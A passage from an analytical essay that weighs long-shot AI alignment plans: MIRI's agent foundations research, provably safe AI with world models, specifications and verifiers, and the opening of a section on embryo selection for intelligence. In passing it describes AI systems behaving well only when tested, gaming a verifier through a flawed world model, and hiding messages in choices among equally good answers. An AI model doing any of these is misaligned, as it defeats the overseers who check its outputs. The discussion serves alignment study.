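Soares and several colleagues defended agent foundations research as "deconfusion", meaning that it makes people less confused. One reply is that other research, including work on real machine learning systems, does this too. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that a loose theory is too many steps from a working AI to help much.

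A more ambitious hope is for a theory exact enough to build an AI from the ground up. Abram Demski of MIRI said he expected people to manage this at some point. Shah doubts that theories of rationality will ever be exact enough to build on, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suspects that good reasoning is messy in its details. Daniel Dewey, who studied the agenda for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thought even an exact theory might be impractical. His example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which is similar in spirit to MIRI's work and doesn't seem to have been useful for real AI systems.

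The most demanding version is a theory that could predict what any agent will do, including a trained network that nobody understands. Critics sometimes attributed this aim to MIRI. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for it, although Wentworth, who was not at MIRI, had done so.

Rice and Manheim also spelled out the argument for prioritizing this work, which requires that AI safety matters, that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and that at least one of the three stronger hopes is sound. MIRI's low opinion of prosaic alignment was therefore part of its argument for agent foundations. Anyone who thinks prosaic alignment has a fair chance of working has much less reason to prioritize agent foundations, even if the mathematics is good.

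### The five tests

Agent foundations does best on the requirement that a method keep working as AI becomes more capable. A theorem about ideal reasoners stays true when a company releases a new model. But it applies to a particular AI only if that AI meets the theorem's conditions, and nobody has shown that a trained network does.

The demand that a method work on the first critical try is hard to apply here, because MIRI never designed an AI that anyone could run. A complete theory might leave fewer surprises, but Soares's warning about Newton's mechanics applies to MIRI's theories too.

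The programme's whole purpose was to understand minds in general, but the pessimists demand an understanding of the particular system that someone is about to run. MIRI knew about this gap. Soares wrote that an AI built on principles like today's would still be too opaque to align, and the 2017 programme was meant to find principles that people could understand. That isn't easy even on paper. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way their logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

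Mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct, which is more than anyone can do with most claims about AI, but a correct proof doesn't show that the theorem matters for alignment. Soares acknowledged that outsiders would have to judge his team's deconfusion work mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He would not accept that kind of evidence from an AI company, yet it left MIRI's funders in much the same position as the regulators he worries about.

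MIRI itself said the work was too slow, but the work has a better record of not contributing to the AI race. Soares expected that his team's new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, and Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the organisation tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Some risk remains, and Wei Dai gave it as a reason he stopped working on decision theory. People learn less from agent foundations than from interpretability about the systems companies run, but agent foundations is also less likely to help anyone build a more dangerous system.

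### What outsiders thought of it

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, carried out the most thorough outside review in 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI chose five of its best recent results for review. Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review the papers. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

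The advisers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Their discussion suggested that the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One paper, on getting proof-checking software to reason about itself, did impress its reviewer. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

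The comparison with a graduate student is a little unfair to MIRI. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, so it could judge what extra hires would add. The fifth result, logical induction, was still unpublished and confidential, so none of the outside academics saw it. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

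Before the review began, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If that's right, a poor review is weak evidence. Suppose you start with even odds that the research is good, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 80 percent of the time if it is good and 90 percent if it isn't. A bad review then lowers the chance that it's good from 50 percent to about 47. But this also leaves a funder with little evidence for judging the research. Yudkowsky would probably challenge a prosaic researcher who said that outsiders would be unimpressed even by a success.

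On the same assumptions, a good review is strong evidence and raises the chance from 50 percent to 67. Open Philanthropy received one the next year. Its first grant had been $500,000, though it could have given $1.5 million a year for two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) reports a grant of $3.75 million over three years, made largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. That was only one person's opinion, and the advisers' views on balance still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. In 2019 it gave another $2.65 million over two years and saw the pros and cons in much the same way.

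Open Philanthropy treated the research as a funder should treat a long shot. It doubted that the research would work but funded it anyway, because the possible benefit was large and few others would.

### How MIRI graded itself

In 2018 MIRI was optimistic about its 2017 research programme. MIRI was trying to find a replacement for gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks through many small corrections. The new method was supposed to apply just as widely but be transparent and easier to align from the start. Soares thought it very possible that MIRI could clear up enough confusion in time, and said nobody on the team expected the research to end soon.

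He wrote in his update that there were many "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" ways to attempt this, but that he and his colleagues believed their own had a shot. This is just the kind of claim critics have in mind. He and his colleagues may have had good reasons, but they had decided not to publish the technical details, so outsiders could not look for flaws.

That year Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote his friends a list of reasons not to despair. When he published it three years later as *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021), he said he would now remove some points, such as the claim that Soares and Yudkowsky "feel pretty good about MIRI's current research". He had also written, correctly, that MIRI's researchers were the kind of people who would drop a line of work if its chances looked too low.

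In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares reported that the 2017 project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI was spending more than $7 million a year by then. Part of the problem was that the project was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the research. The older mathematical work continued, and MIRI named two new theories as its most interesting public output of the year. One, by Scott Garrabrant, describes agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The other, by Vanessa Kosoy, concerns reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

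MIRI held its favourite project to its own deadline and announced the failure more plainly than most research organisations do. In the same statement, it said the setback had not made its leaders any less pessimistic about other people's proposals.

Soares gave three possible reasons for the failure and said he didn't know which was right. MIRI might have carried out a good plan badly, in which case its failure would have no bearing on anyone else's plan. The subject might be very hard in itself, which would be bad news for everybody. Or the underlying theory might have been flawed. In that case, MIRI's leaders had probably relied on some of the same ideas when they judged the rest of the field, and they should have trusted those judgements less. Soares couldn't rule this out and still had some hope for the theory. He could reasonably have shown a little more doubt about his verdicts on other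 people's theories too.

### The argument of 2021

In 2021 MIRI published a discussion in which Yudkowsky described most work in the field as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments. He said most people in alignment tried far harder to explain why their work might matter than Yudkowsky and the older MIRI team ever had. He thought MIRI's mathematical approach had not achieved enough to justify MIRI's contempt for other people. He had also mentored newcomers who thought they needed a lot of advanced mathematics before they could contribute, and he blamed MIRI's influence for that belief.

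Another commenter asked Shimi to explain how prosaic alignment could lead to success. He answered that the question had a "weird double standard feel". He said posts about prosaic methods already included a story of how those methods might succeed, so if Yudkowsky thought they were all doomed, he needed to show why. Shimi then listed work he found promising, by Wentworth, Christiano, Stuart Armstrong, Evan Hubinger and the group EleutherAI.

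Bensinger pointed out that Yudkowsky liked some of the same work. Yudkowsky had singled out Christiano and Armstrong as unusually good, and had asked Bensinger to publicise a post by Wentworth. Hubinger was on MIRI's staff. Bensinger said Shimi was treating the dispute as a contest for status between MIRI's research and everyone else's, whereas Yudkowsky thought that no one, including MIRI, had made much progress compared with the size of the problem.

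This is a good answer to the claim that pessimists demand more of their rivals than of themselves. Yudkowsky gave MIRI's research a failing grade too, and the 2020 statement shows that he and Soares had acted on that judgment by giving up their main project. Shimi accepted this and changed his reading of Yudkowsky. He had thought Yudkowsky meant that other researchers were only pretending to care about alignment, and now thought he meant that their work might be interesting but didn't bring a solution much closer.

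The claim that pessimists assume kinder conditions for their own plans hardly applies here. MIRI judged its own work and everyone else's against the same deadline, and it didn't assume a halt to AI development for either.

Bensinger's reply does not address the claim that pessimists search their own plans less thoroughly for flaws, which was closer to Shimi's original complaint. If prosaic researchers have to explain how their work leads to a safe AI, critics get a chain of steps to attack. MIRI had published a general case for deconfusion but not the details of its 2017 programme, which left critics less to attack, and in 2022 Rice and Manheim still had to work out which of four cases its supporters were making.

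In 2018, Yudkowsky and Soares felt pretty good about their own research and very bad about most other people's. By 2021, Yudkowsky was pessimistic about everything, so his verdicts were even-handed. Bensinger later commented under Yudkowsky's list that MIRI had expected its search for a more alignable kind of AI to fail, but had thought it worth trying. That would make the search an honest long shot, but many prosaic alignment researchers would describe their own work the same way.

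One commenter told Bensinger that he didn't have a good picture of how MIRI looked from outside. The commenter said that most of MIRI's public work was about logic and decision theory, that MIRI had given its former machine learning agenda low priority, and that the people working on that agenda had left. The commenter added that Yudkowsky often called machine learning research a dead end and rarely praised any of it. Bensinger agreed that Shimi's impression was understandable, but insisted that a low opinion of most machine learning work on alignment was different from contempt for experiments. MIRI's software programme supports that distinction.

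### After MIRI

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter, MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such research producing significant results in the time available. A little over a month after losing his job, Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

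A surprised reader of the newsletter asked why MIRI, which was campaigning for a halt to gain time, wouldn't pay for theory that people would need later. Someone from MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. Soares and Yudkowsky had already said that people should become more intelligent before they attempt technical alignment at all, so even if a halt provided decades, they wouldn't have put today's mathematicians first. They judged their own programme as harshly as anyone else's, so the remaining question is whether they hold the plans they now prefer to a lower standard.

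Not everyone at MIRI agrees with the low grade. One employee, giving a personal opinion after the 2025 book came out, called the team a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That counts as a success if the aim was to help people think more clearly, but it isn't enough to show that anyone is closer to an AI that can safely be switched on.

The research has continued elsewhere. Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety had several entries for it in 2025. Some people were still working on how an AI could modify itself without losing its goals, a problem from MIRI's original agenda. Kosoy and others were developing a mathematical theory of agents that would cover both humans and the kind of AI people want, and define what it means for two agents to be aligned. Wentworth and Sam Eisenstat, who had been on the MIRI team, were among those working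 on a theory of how a mind's concepts are organised and when they can be translated into another mind's. With such a theory, researchers might be able to find the part of an AI that works like a goal and replace it with what its users value. Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so their list is better evidence that people are doing this work than that it is succeeding.

When Soares and Yudkowsky gave their reasons for losing hope that MIRI's mathematical programme could finish in time, AI could not yet do much original mathematics. AI systems have since become very good at proving theorems, so the two may have underestimated how fast the work could go. One commenter on the 2024 newsletter had drafted an open letter arguing that MIRI should keep the theory ready for a period when AI could help with the research. Soares and Yudkowsky have not returned to the programme,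 though, and in their 2025 book they still put their hopes in a halt to AI development and in more intelligent humans.

How much AI could speed up this research depends on what was slowing it down. In 2020 MIRI said that progress often stalled because researchers were looking at a problem in the wrong way or had no simple formal way to state it. With an AI that proves theorems, researchers can find out within hours whether a definition has the consequences they hoped for, and then try another. They still have to judge whether the definition captures what they meant by a goal, or by aiming a mind at one. If they leave that judgment to the AI as well, they are relying on an AI to do their alignment research, one of the prosaic plans that Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

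The theorem provers are also awkward for the programme because they came out of deep learning and are good at guessing which mathematical claims are true, although nobody built them as logical inductors. Open Philanthropy's advisers had warned in 2016 that the mathematics would be least useful if AI developed this way. MIRI's defenders can reply that MIRI never offered logical induction as a way to build anything, and that it was worried precisely about people who can build a mind without understanding it.

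## Provably safe AI

AI that can prove theorems is more directly useful to another long shot, provably safe AI. Its backers want proofs about what an AI, or something it has made, can do to the world, and such proofs can be enormous. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

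A computer checked all 13 million lines of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so people only had to read the theorem's statement, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Much of the argument about provable safety is over whether anyone can write "this AI won't harm people" that precisely.

### The three parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of the plan. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who have warned about AI. An AI system counts as "guaranteed safe" if its makers can supply three things.

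The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. If a full proof isn't feasible, a proven limit on the probability of harm is enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, and level 3 is a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a proof that the model agrees with the laws of physics. A level 5 proof holds in every possible world, so it needs no model.

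Specifications run from level 0 to level 7. Level 1 is a panel of human judges. Level 2 is a text in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude would roughly fit here. A level 7 specification would cover everything humans might want in any situation.

The case for provably safe AI rests on the weakness of testing. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI could also recognise a test and behave well only there. Dalrymple and colleagues make a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent a decade. This is a good argument for theory, though engineers also had many collapsed bridges to learn from.

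### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a factory has a water tank 10 metres deep. A controller reads the level once a minute and orders the inlet valve to close whenever the reading is 9 metres or more. The specification is that the water never rises above 10 metres.

The world model assumes that the sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 metres, that the open valve raises the level by at most 0.2 metres a minute, that the valve shuts completely within 2 minutes of the order, and that water has no other way in.

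The proof works through the worst case. The sensor reads just under 9 metres when the true level is almost 9.1, so the controller leaves the valve open. By the next reading, a minute later, the level may be 9.3. The controller orders the valve to close, and in the 2 minutes this takes the level rises by at most another 0.4 metres. The highest it can get is

9 + 0.1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 9.7 metres.

The controller won't open the valve again until a reading falls below 9 metres, and then the same argument applies again. If the tank starts below 9 metres, it never overflows.

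Now someone fits a stronger pump that raises the level by 0.4 metres a minute. The sum becomes 9 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 3 = 10.3, and the tank overflows. Every step of the proof is still correct, but it applies only to a tank with the old pump.

Engineers can protect themselves by assuming less about the pump's rate. The argument works for any rate r as long as 9.1 + 3r is below 10, so they only need to know that the pump stays under 0.3 metres a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend cautious models like this, which allow for more than is likely to happen. But if the model allows any rate at all, engineers can't prove that the tank won't flood, because a big enough pump would flood it before the valve could shut.

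The specification may also be wrong. A controller that never opens the valve satisfies it, but if the tank feeds the fire sprinklers, they could be left without water.

AI is making control software faster to write. Soni reports in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* that Harmonic's AI rebuilt part of an American fusion lab's reactor-control software in four hours, from one research paper and a 254-word prompt. A proof that such software keeps the reactor safe would still need true assumptions about the plasma.

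Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple formula to account for doubts about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees that the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the tank's assumptions have a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any given minute, the guarantee over a year of 525,600 minutes is only about 59 percent. At one in a billion, it is 99.95 percent.

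For a valve, an engineer can estimate ε from maintenance records, but nobody has such records for a superintelligence. The value of ε may also depend on what the system is trying to do. Unlike the water in a valve, an AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept could easily settle on one that passes only because the model is wrong.

### "The only path"

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the 17 authors, had gone further in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". They reasoned that even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. Since checking a proof is far easier than finding one, people could let an untrusted AI look for proofs and rely only on a small, simple checker.

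That is a good reason to like proofs, but it doesn't show that only proofs could work. One argument for that stronger claim uses Gödel's completeness theorem to conclude that any safety property a system has must have a proof. Since a complex system is unlikely to be safe by accident, the argument goes, its designers should find that proof.

The theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every situation the assumptions allow. The factory's tank might stay safe for 50 years because nobody changes the pump. Without an assumption about the pump, nobody can prove that the tank will stay safe, even though it will. And even when a proof exists, people may never find it. Dalrymple and colleagues make the more careful claim that tests alone can't justify high confidence in very capable systems.

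### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the real world is too messy for strong proofs. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and even if they did, nobody could collect accurate enough models and data about starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Engineers have understood these limits for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that leading AI safety researchers have mostly dismissed them.

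The main defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, treats Dickson's essay as one of the two most substantive critiques. Supporters had already complained that he made the plan sound more absolute than it is. He wrote that most of them believe in proofs that can "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%". Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can itself contain probabilities, so the plan aims for a known limit on the risk. This correction is fair, though someone then has to justify the number chosen as the limit.

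The defenders respond to the objection about missing rules by saying that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification calls for, so it doesn't have to be complete. The tank proof, for example, includes nothing about molecules. The model can also include uncertainty about itself.

This works much better for tanks than for living things. One use Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is putting a limit on how harmful a molecule designed by an automated lab could be. The other critique the defence singles out is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says proposals in biology require something like a thousand years of progress. He says about 40 percent of RNA "is just unknown", and mentions a recent discovery that some of it assembles itself into rectangles in the gut, for reasons no one understands.

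Engineers can monitor the starting conditions for signs that the model no longer matches the world. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called such monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That's a little unfair, because the guarantee was always conditional, and a monitor checks whether the conditions still hold. An alarm that goes off when the tank fills faster than 0.2 metres a minute would detect the new pump on its first day. But monitoring helps only if somebody has time to respond, and pessimists worry about failures that leave no time.

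Omohundro answered Dickson's appeal to engineering experience in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed that engineers can't verify arbitrary software, but said they don't have to, because they can design systems with verification in mind. He also expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026, which it has. Another commenter, a great fan of software that carries its own proofs, still found the proposals Dickson attacked "wildly unrealistic".

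### People in the model

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior could be both accurate and easy to understand, and they point out that such a model would itself be a human-level AI. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. But if that range includes almost anything, even harmless advice can't be proved safe, because someone might use the AI's advice about fertiliser to build a bomb.

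*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says the approach is meant for AI that may be unsafe to talk to directly, because it might understand human psychology well enough to exploit it. A critic in the comments asked how anyone would model psychology cautiously enough, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it. The critic also asked what share of valuable work the approach would cover if the real plan was to use such an AI only for tasks with a single checkable answer.

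Requiring a single answer is meant to stop an AI from sending messages through its choice of answer. If 1,024 delivery schedules are equally good, an AI can send 10 bits of information by picking one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A hostile AI could use many such choices to influence people or other machines. Enough tie-breaking rules would leave only one acceptable schedule.

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple estimated that provably safe AI could serve 5 to 12 percent of GDP. That would be a huge industry, but most of the economy would still have to use another kind of AI or none.

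### Where the difficulty goes

Pessimists fault training for aiming at a stand-in for what people want, but a written specification is also a stand-in. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a simple measure of harm may work in normal situations and fail badly once a system optimises for it, so a specification may need to be "highly accurate" for an AI that is good at planning.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines guaranteed safe AI as requiring a world model that includes every future effect that matters to the specification. This assumes away most of what makes alignment hard. A researcher trying to align AI built with current methods could assume away the difficulty in the same way, by defining "adequately trained" AI as AI whose good behavior carries over to every new situation.

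Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a real advantage, because the factory's engineers can inspect the pump, while nobody can yet identify which assumption inside a trained network will fail.

The same paper objects that any test has to assume that conditions in use will resemble conditions in the test. But if every strategy relies on assumptions, that can't by itself count against testing. The objection favours proofs only if the assumptions in a world model are easier to check, or more likely to be true, than the one behind a test. They are for a tank, but nobody has shown that they are for an AI that advises governments or designs medicines.

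They also reply that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This seems right, but the AI's world model could be as opaque as the rest of it. A good tennis player can predict where the ball will land without being able to write down the equations. An accurate but opaque simulator is only level 1 on their own scale, and people would have to trust it for much the same reasons they trust a trained model now.

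The ambitious version of the plan is held to a lower standard if its backers reject prosaic alignment for using imperfect stand-ins for what people want, then assume an adequate specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the difficulty of specification at length and list several ways to address it, so they don't simply assume it away. The less ambitious version doesn't need the assumption because it only covers things like software, where people can write down what they want.

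### Proofs for 123 libraries

The software version has made fast progress. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had proved safety properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared code that other programs use. Anthropic did the work with a verification firm, Theorem, and the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина describes it in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Bugs in Software").

Many libraries come with small test programs that feed them huge numbers of random inputs to see if anything crashes, but testers can never try every input. Claude turned these test programs into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls the library, would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

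Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed, and in some cases it fixed the code and proved the new version correct. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

Anthropic compares this with seL4, the small core of an operating system, which took experts 20 person-years to verify. But the seL4 proof covers much more. It shows that the code does what its specification says, while Claude's proofs mostly rule out crashes, so a library could pass and still give the wrong answer every time. Claude's proofs also apply only to inputs up to a set size, in programs that do one thing at a time, on one family of processors (RISC-V) and in a simplified model of Linux.

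The results badly weaken the objection that proofs take too much expert labour. They do little to answer Dickson's complaint about the physical world, because a processor is about as easy to prove things about as any physical system. Its designers specified how it behaves, and a program starts in a known state. Even so, a proof that treats memory as reliable doesn't cover Rowhammer, an attack that changes bits in some memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows.

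As proofs get easier to produce, more of the work is deciding what to prove. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment on 21 known logic bugs, where a program breaks a rule it should follow. Claude Mythos 5 found all 21 when researchers told it the rule and had it write an informal proof that the code obeyed it, but only 8 when it had to work out the rule from the code.

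Newer models are better at working out the rule. With a different method, in which the model simply reviews the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug without help and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, because later models could recall most of the older bugs. But of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five. AI may therefore help write specifications too. But inferring what an image decoder is for is easier than inferring what humanity wants, and people would have to decide whether the AI had inferred it correctly.

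Clark Barrett, another of the 17 authors, has co-founded a company that uses AI to verify software. Metz describes the company and its competitors in *Cyber Defence*, and notes that someone must first specify how an application should behave. Even then, the application may do unexpected things that let hackers in.

### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made the largest public attempt at the wider plan. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that AI could run systems like power grids and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a model of the world.

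In November 2025 ARIA ended its search for a team to train specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have picked no one, because he now expected ordinary AI companies to produce most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work into tools for writing models and proofs.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the agency later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems. ARIA said rapid advances in AI had disproved one of the programme's founding assumptions, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The first projects would still finish, including one in which researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024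 paper, took over.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where there is a precedent. In an earlier American military project, systems built with verified parts such as seL4 withstood expert attackers, even on a crewed helicopter. The programme's funding runs until the end of 2027. On the podcast, Dalrymple expected usable tools by then, including Kolm, an early-stage database for proofs.

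ARIA deserves credit for changing course in public. But the gatekeeper was the part of the plan that connected the mathematics to humanity's survival. Secure firewalls would make it harder for a hostile AI to break into computer systems, but they don't stop anyone from building such an AI.

### The five tests

A proof about a piece of software holds even if a much smarter AI wrote the software, so provable safety comes closer than prosaic alignment to meeting the demand that a method keep working as AI becomes more capable. This advantage shrinks when the proof is about the open world, because the proof then relies on a model of the world, and a smarter AI is also better at finding errors in that model.

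Provably safe AI does worst on the requirement that a plan work on the first critical try. People can't wait for a failure to reveal a missing line in the specification for a superintelligence, the way they can discover a bad pump when it floods a factory.

Backers don't try to pass the test of understanding the system's mind. Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee would hold even if nobody could interpret the AI. On the podcast, Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they build a strong enough container. The AI works inside the container, and only outputs that come with proofs are let out. If the container holds, it is reasonable to exempt the plan from this test. A prosaic researcher who proposed to box an untrusted AI and check its outputs could ask for the same exemption.

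People can check the proofs, or at least trust a small program to do it. This doesn't show that the specifications and assumptions are right, and according to Ammann's thesis, trust increasingly rests on them. The system people use may also differ from the one the proof describes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves which AI model wrote a given reply. This could help an inspector confirm that a company is running the model it had approved, but not that the reply is safe. Anthropic doesn't promise that the published paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

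The plan has a timing problem, by ARIA's own account. It may also speed up the AI race. Dalrymple said in 2025 that AI companies were eager for hard new tasks to train their models on, and that ARIA's free tools could help those models improve at formal reasoning. He called this a "win-win". Anyone who, like Soares, counts such help against interpretability research should also count it against this plan.

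### Which backers are pessimists

Yudkowsky and Soares don't back provably safe AI. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, in the supplement to their book, answers "No." They say it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will be good, because people might be wrong about how the world works. This is close to Dickson's objection, so critics can't accuse them of holding this long shot to a lower standard.

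Tegmark and Omohundro are more open to the charge of a double standard. If proof is the only path, every other kind of alignment research fails, and they need to explain how to get the specification right better than the approaches they reject do. The 2024 paper calls the main alternatives inadequate, but its authors disagree on many points, and a person can want proofs for power stations without thinking that prosaic alignment is doomed. Ammann's thesis lists as an open question whether alignment methods will keep working as AI improves. She also says that how much AI can help with the proofs depends on how aligned it is, so her programme would benefit if prosaic alignment succeeded.

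Dalrymple, once a pessimist, says on the podcast that his estimate of the chance of doom has fallen from between 70 and 80 percent in 2022 to below 5 percent now. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a January 2026 dialogue in Vals, he explains that AlphaGo alarmed him by showing that a machine could become a brilliant strategist without learning any human values. Language models read human literature first, and he thinks this gives them a good enough idea of goodness that further training, and even self-improvement, will probably make them better. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* points out that a 5 percent risk of extinction could still be the biggest threat humanity faces.

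His evidence comes largely from long conversations with the models. He calls it so empirical "that I can't even transfer the evidence", and suggests that people talk to the models themselves. This may be good evidence, but it is far from a proof. Soares would say that a model that only predicts what wise people like to hear would pass the same test.

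## Intelligence enhancement: whether it could arrive in time

Yudkowsky and Soares don't back provable safety and have given up on MIRI's own mathematical approach, so they apply a double standard only if they judge the plan they now prefer more leniently. That plan is to halt AI development and then enhance human intelligence. Biologists can already describe most of the steps for enhancement, but enhanced children would need about 20 years to grow up, and AI companies may need only a year or two to automate their own research.

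### Picking the best embryo

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and place an embryo in the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing many people's DNA with measurements of the trait, such as IQ scores. Parents who wanted a cleverer child could choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

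Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain in IQ is

gain = i × r × s.

Here i is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and for IQ in the whole population it is 15 points. The correlation between the score and IQ within a family is r, and s is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings.

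With ten embryos, i is 1.54. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, which makes s about 15 × √(1 − 0.5) = 10.6 points. For r, a first guess comes from *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), where Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains just over 12 percent of the variation in IQ. The square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, so the gain is

1.54 × 0.35 × 10.6 = 5.7 IQ points.

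This is probably too high. The 12 percent figure comes from comparing people in different families. Parents who pass on helpful variants also tend to provide helpful homes, so the score partly reflects the effect of the home. Siblings share a home, so the score predicts the differences between them less well. If r is 0.25, the gain is about 4 points.

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. Even at the generous value of r, the best of 100 embryos would gain about 9 points and the best of 1,000 about 12, and IVF rarely produces close to 100. Parents might reasonably want a gain of that size, but it won't produce a generation of people as capable as Einstein.

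### Many generations in a dish

Repeated selection is meant to overcome the shortage of embryos. Researchers would take cells from the best embryo in each batch, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make a new batch, and choose again. Nobody would be born until the last round, so each generation might take months instead of decades. Five rounds that each added 4 IQ points would add about 20 in total, or somewhat less because the embryos would become more alike.

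Benson-Tilsen also describes versions that don't use embryos. In one, researchers would make cells in a dish go through meiosis, the division that shuffles a person's chromosomes to produce eggs and sperm, and keep the cells with the best scores. In another, they would pick the best individual chromosomes and combine them in one cell. With gene editing, they would change the variants directly in a stem cell, using a tool such as CRISPR. Enthusiasts think a few hundred edits to one cell could produce someone smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

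Benson-Tilsen estimates that selecting cells in a dish could raise the polygenic score by 10 standard deviations. The score explains more than a ninth of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is more than a third. Raising the score by that much would therefore raise IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

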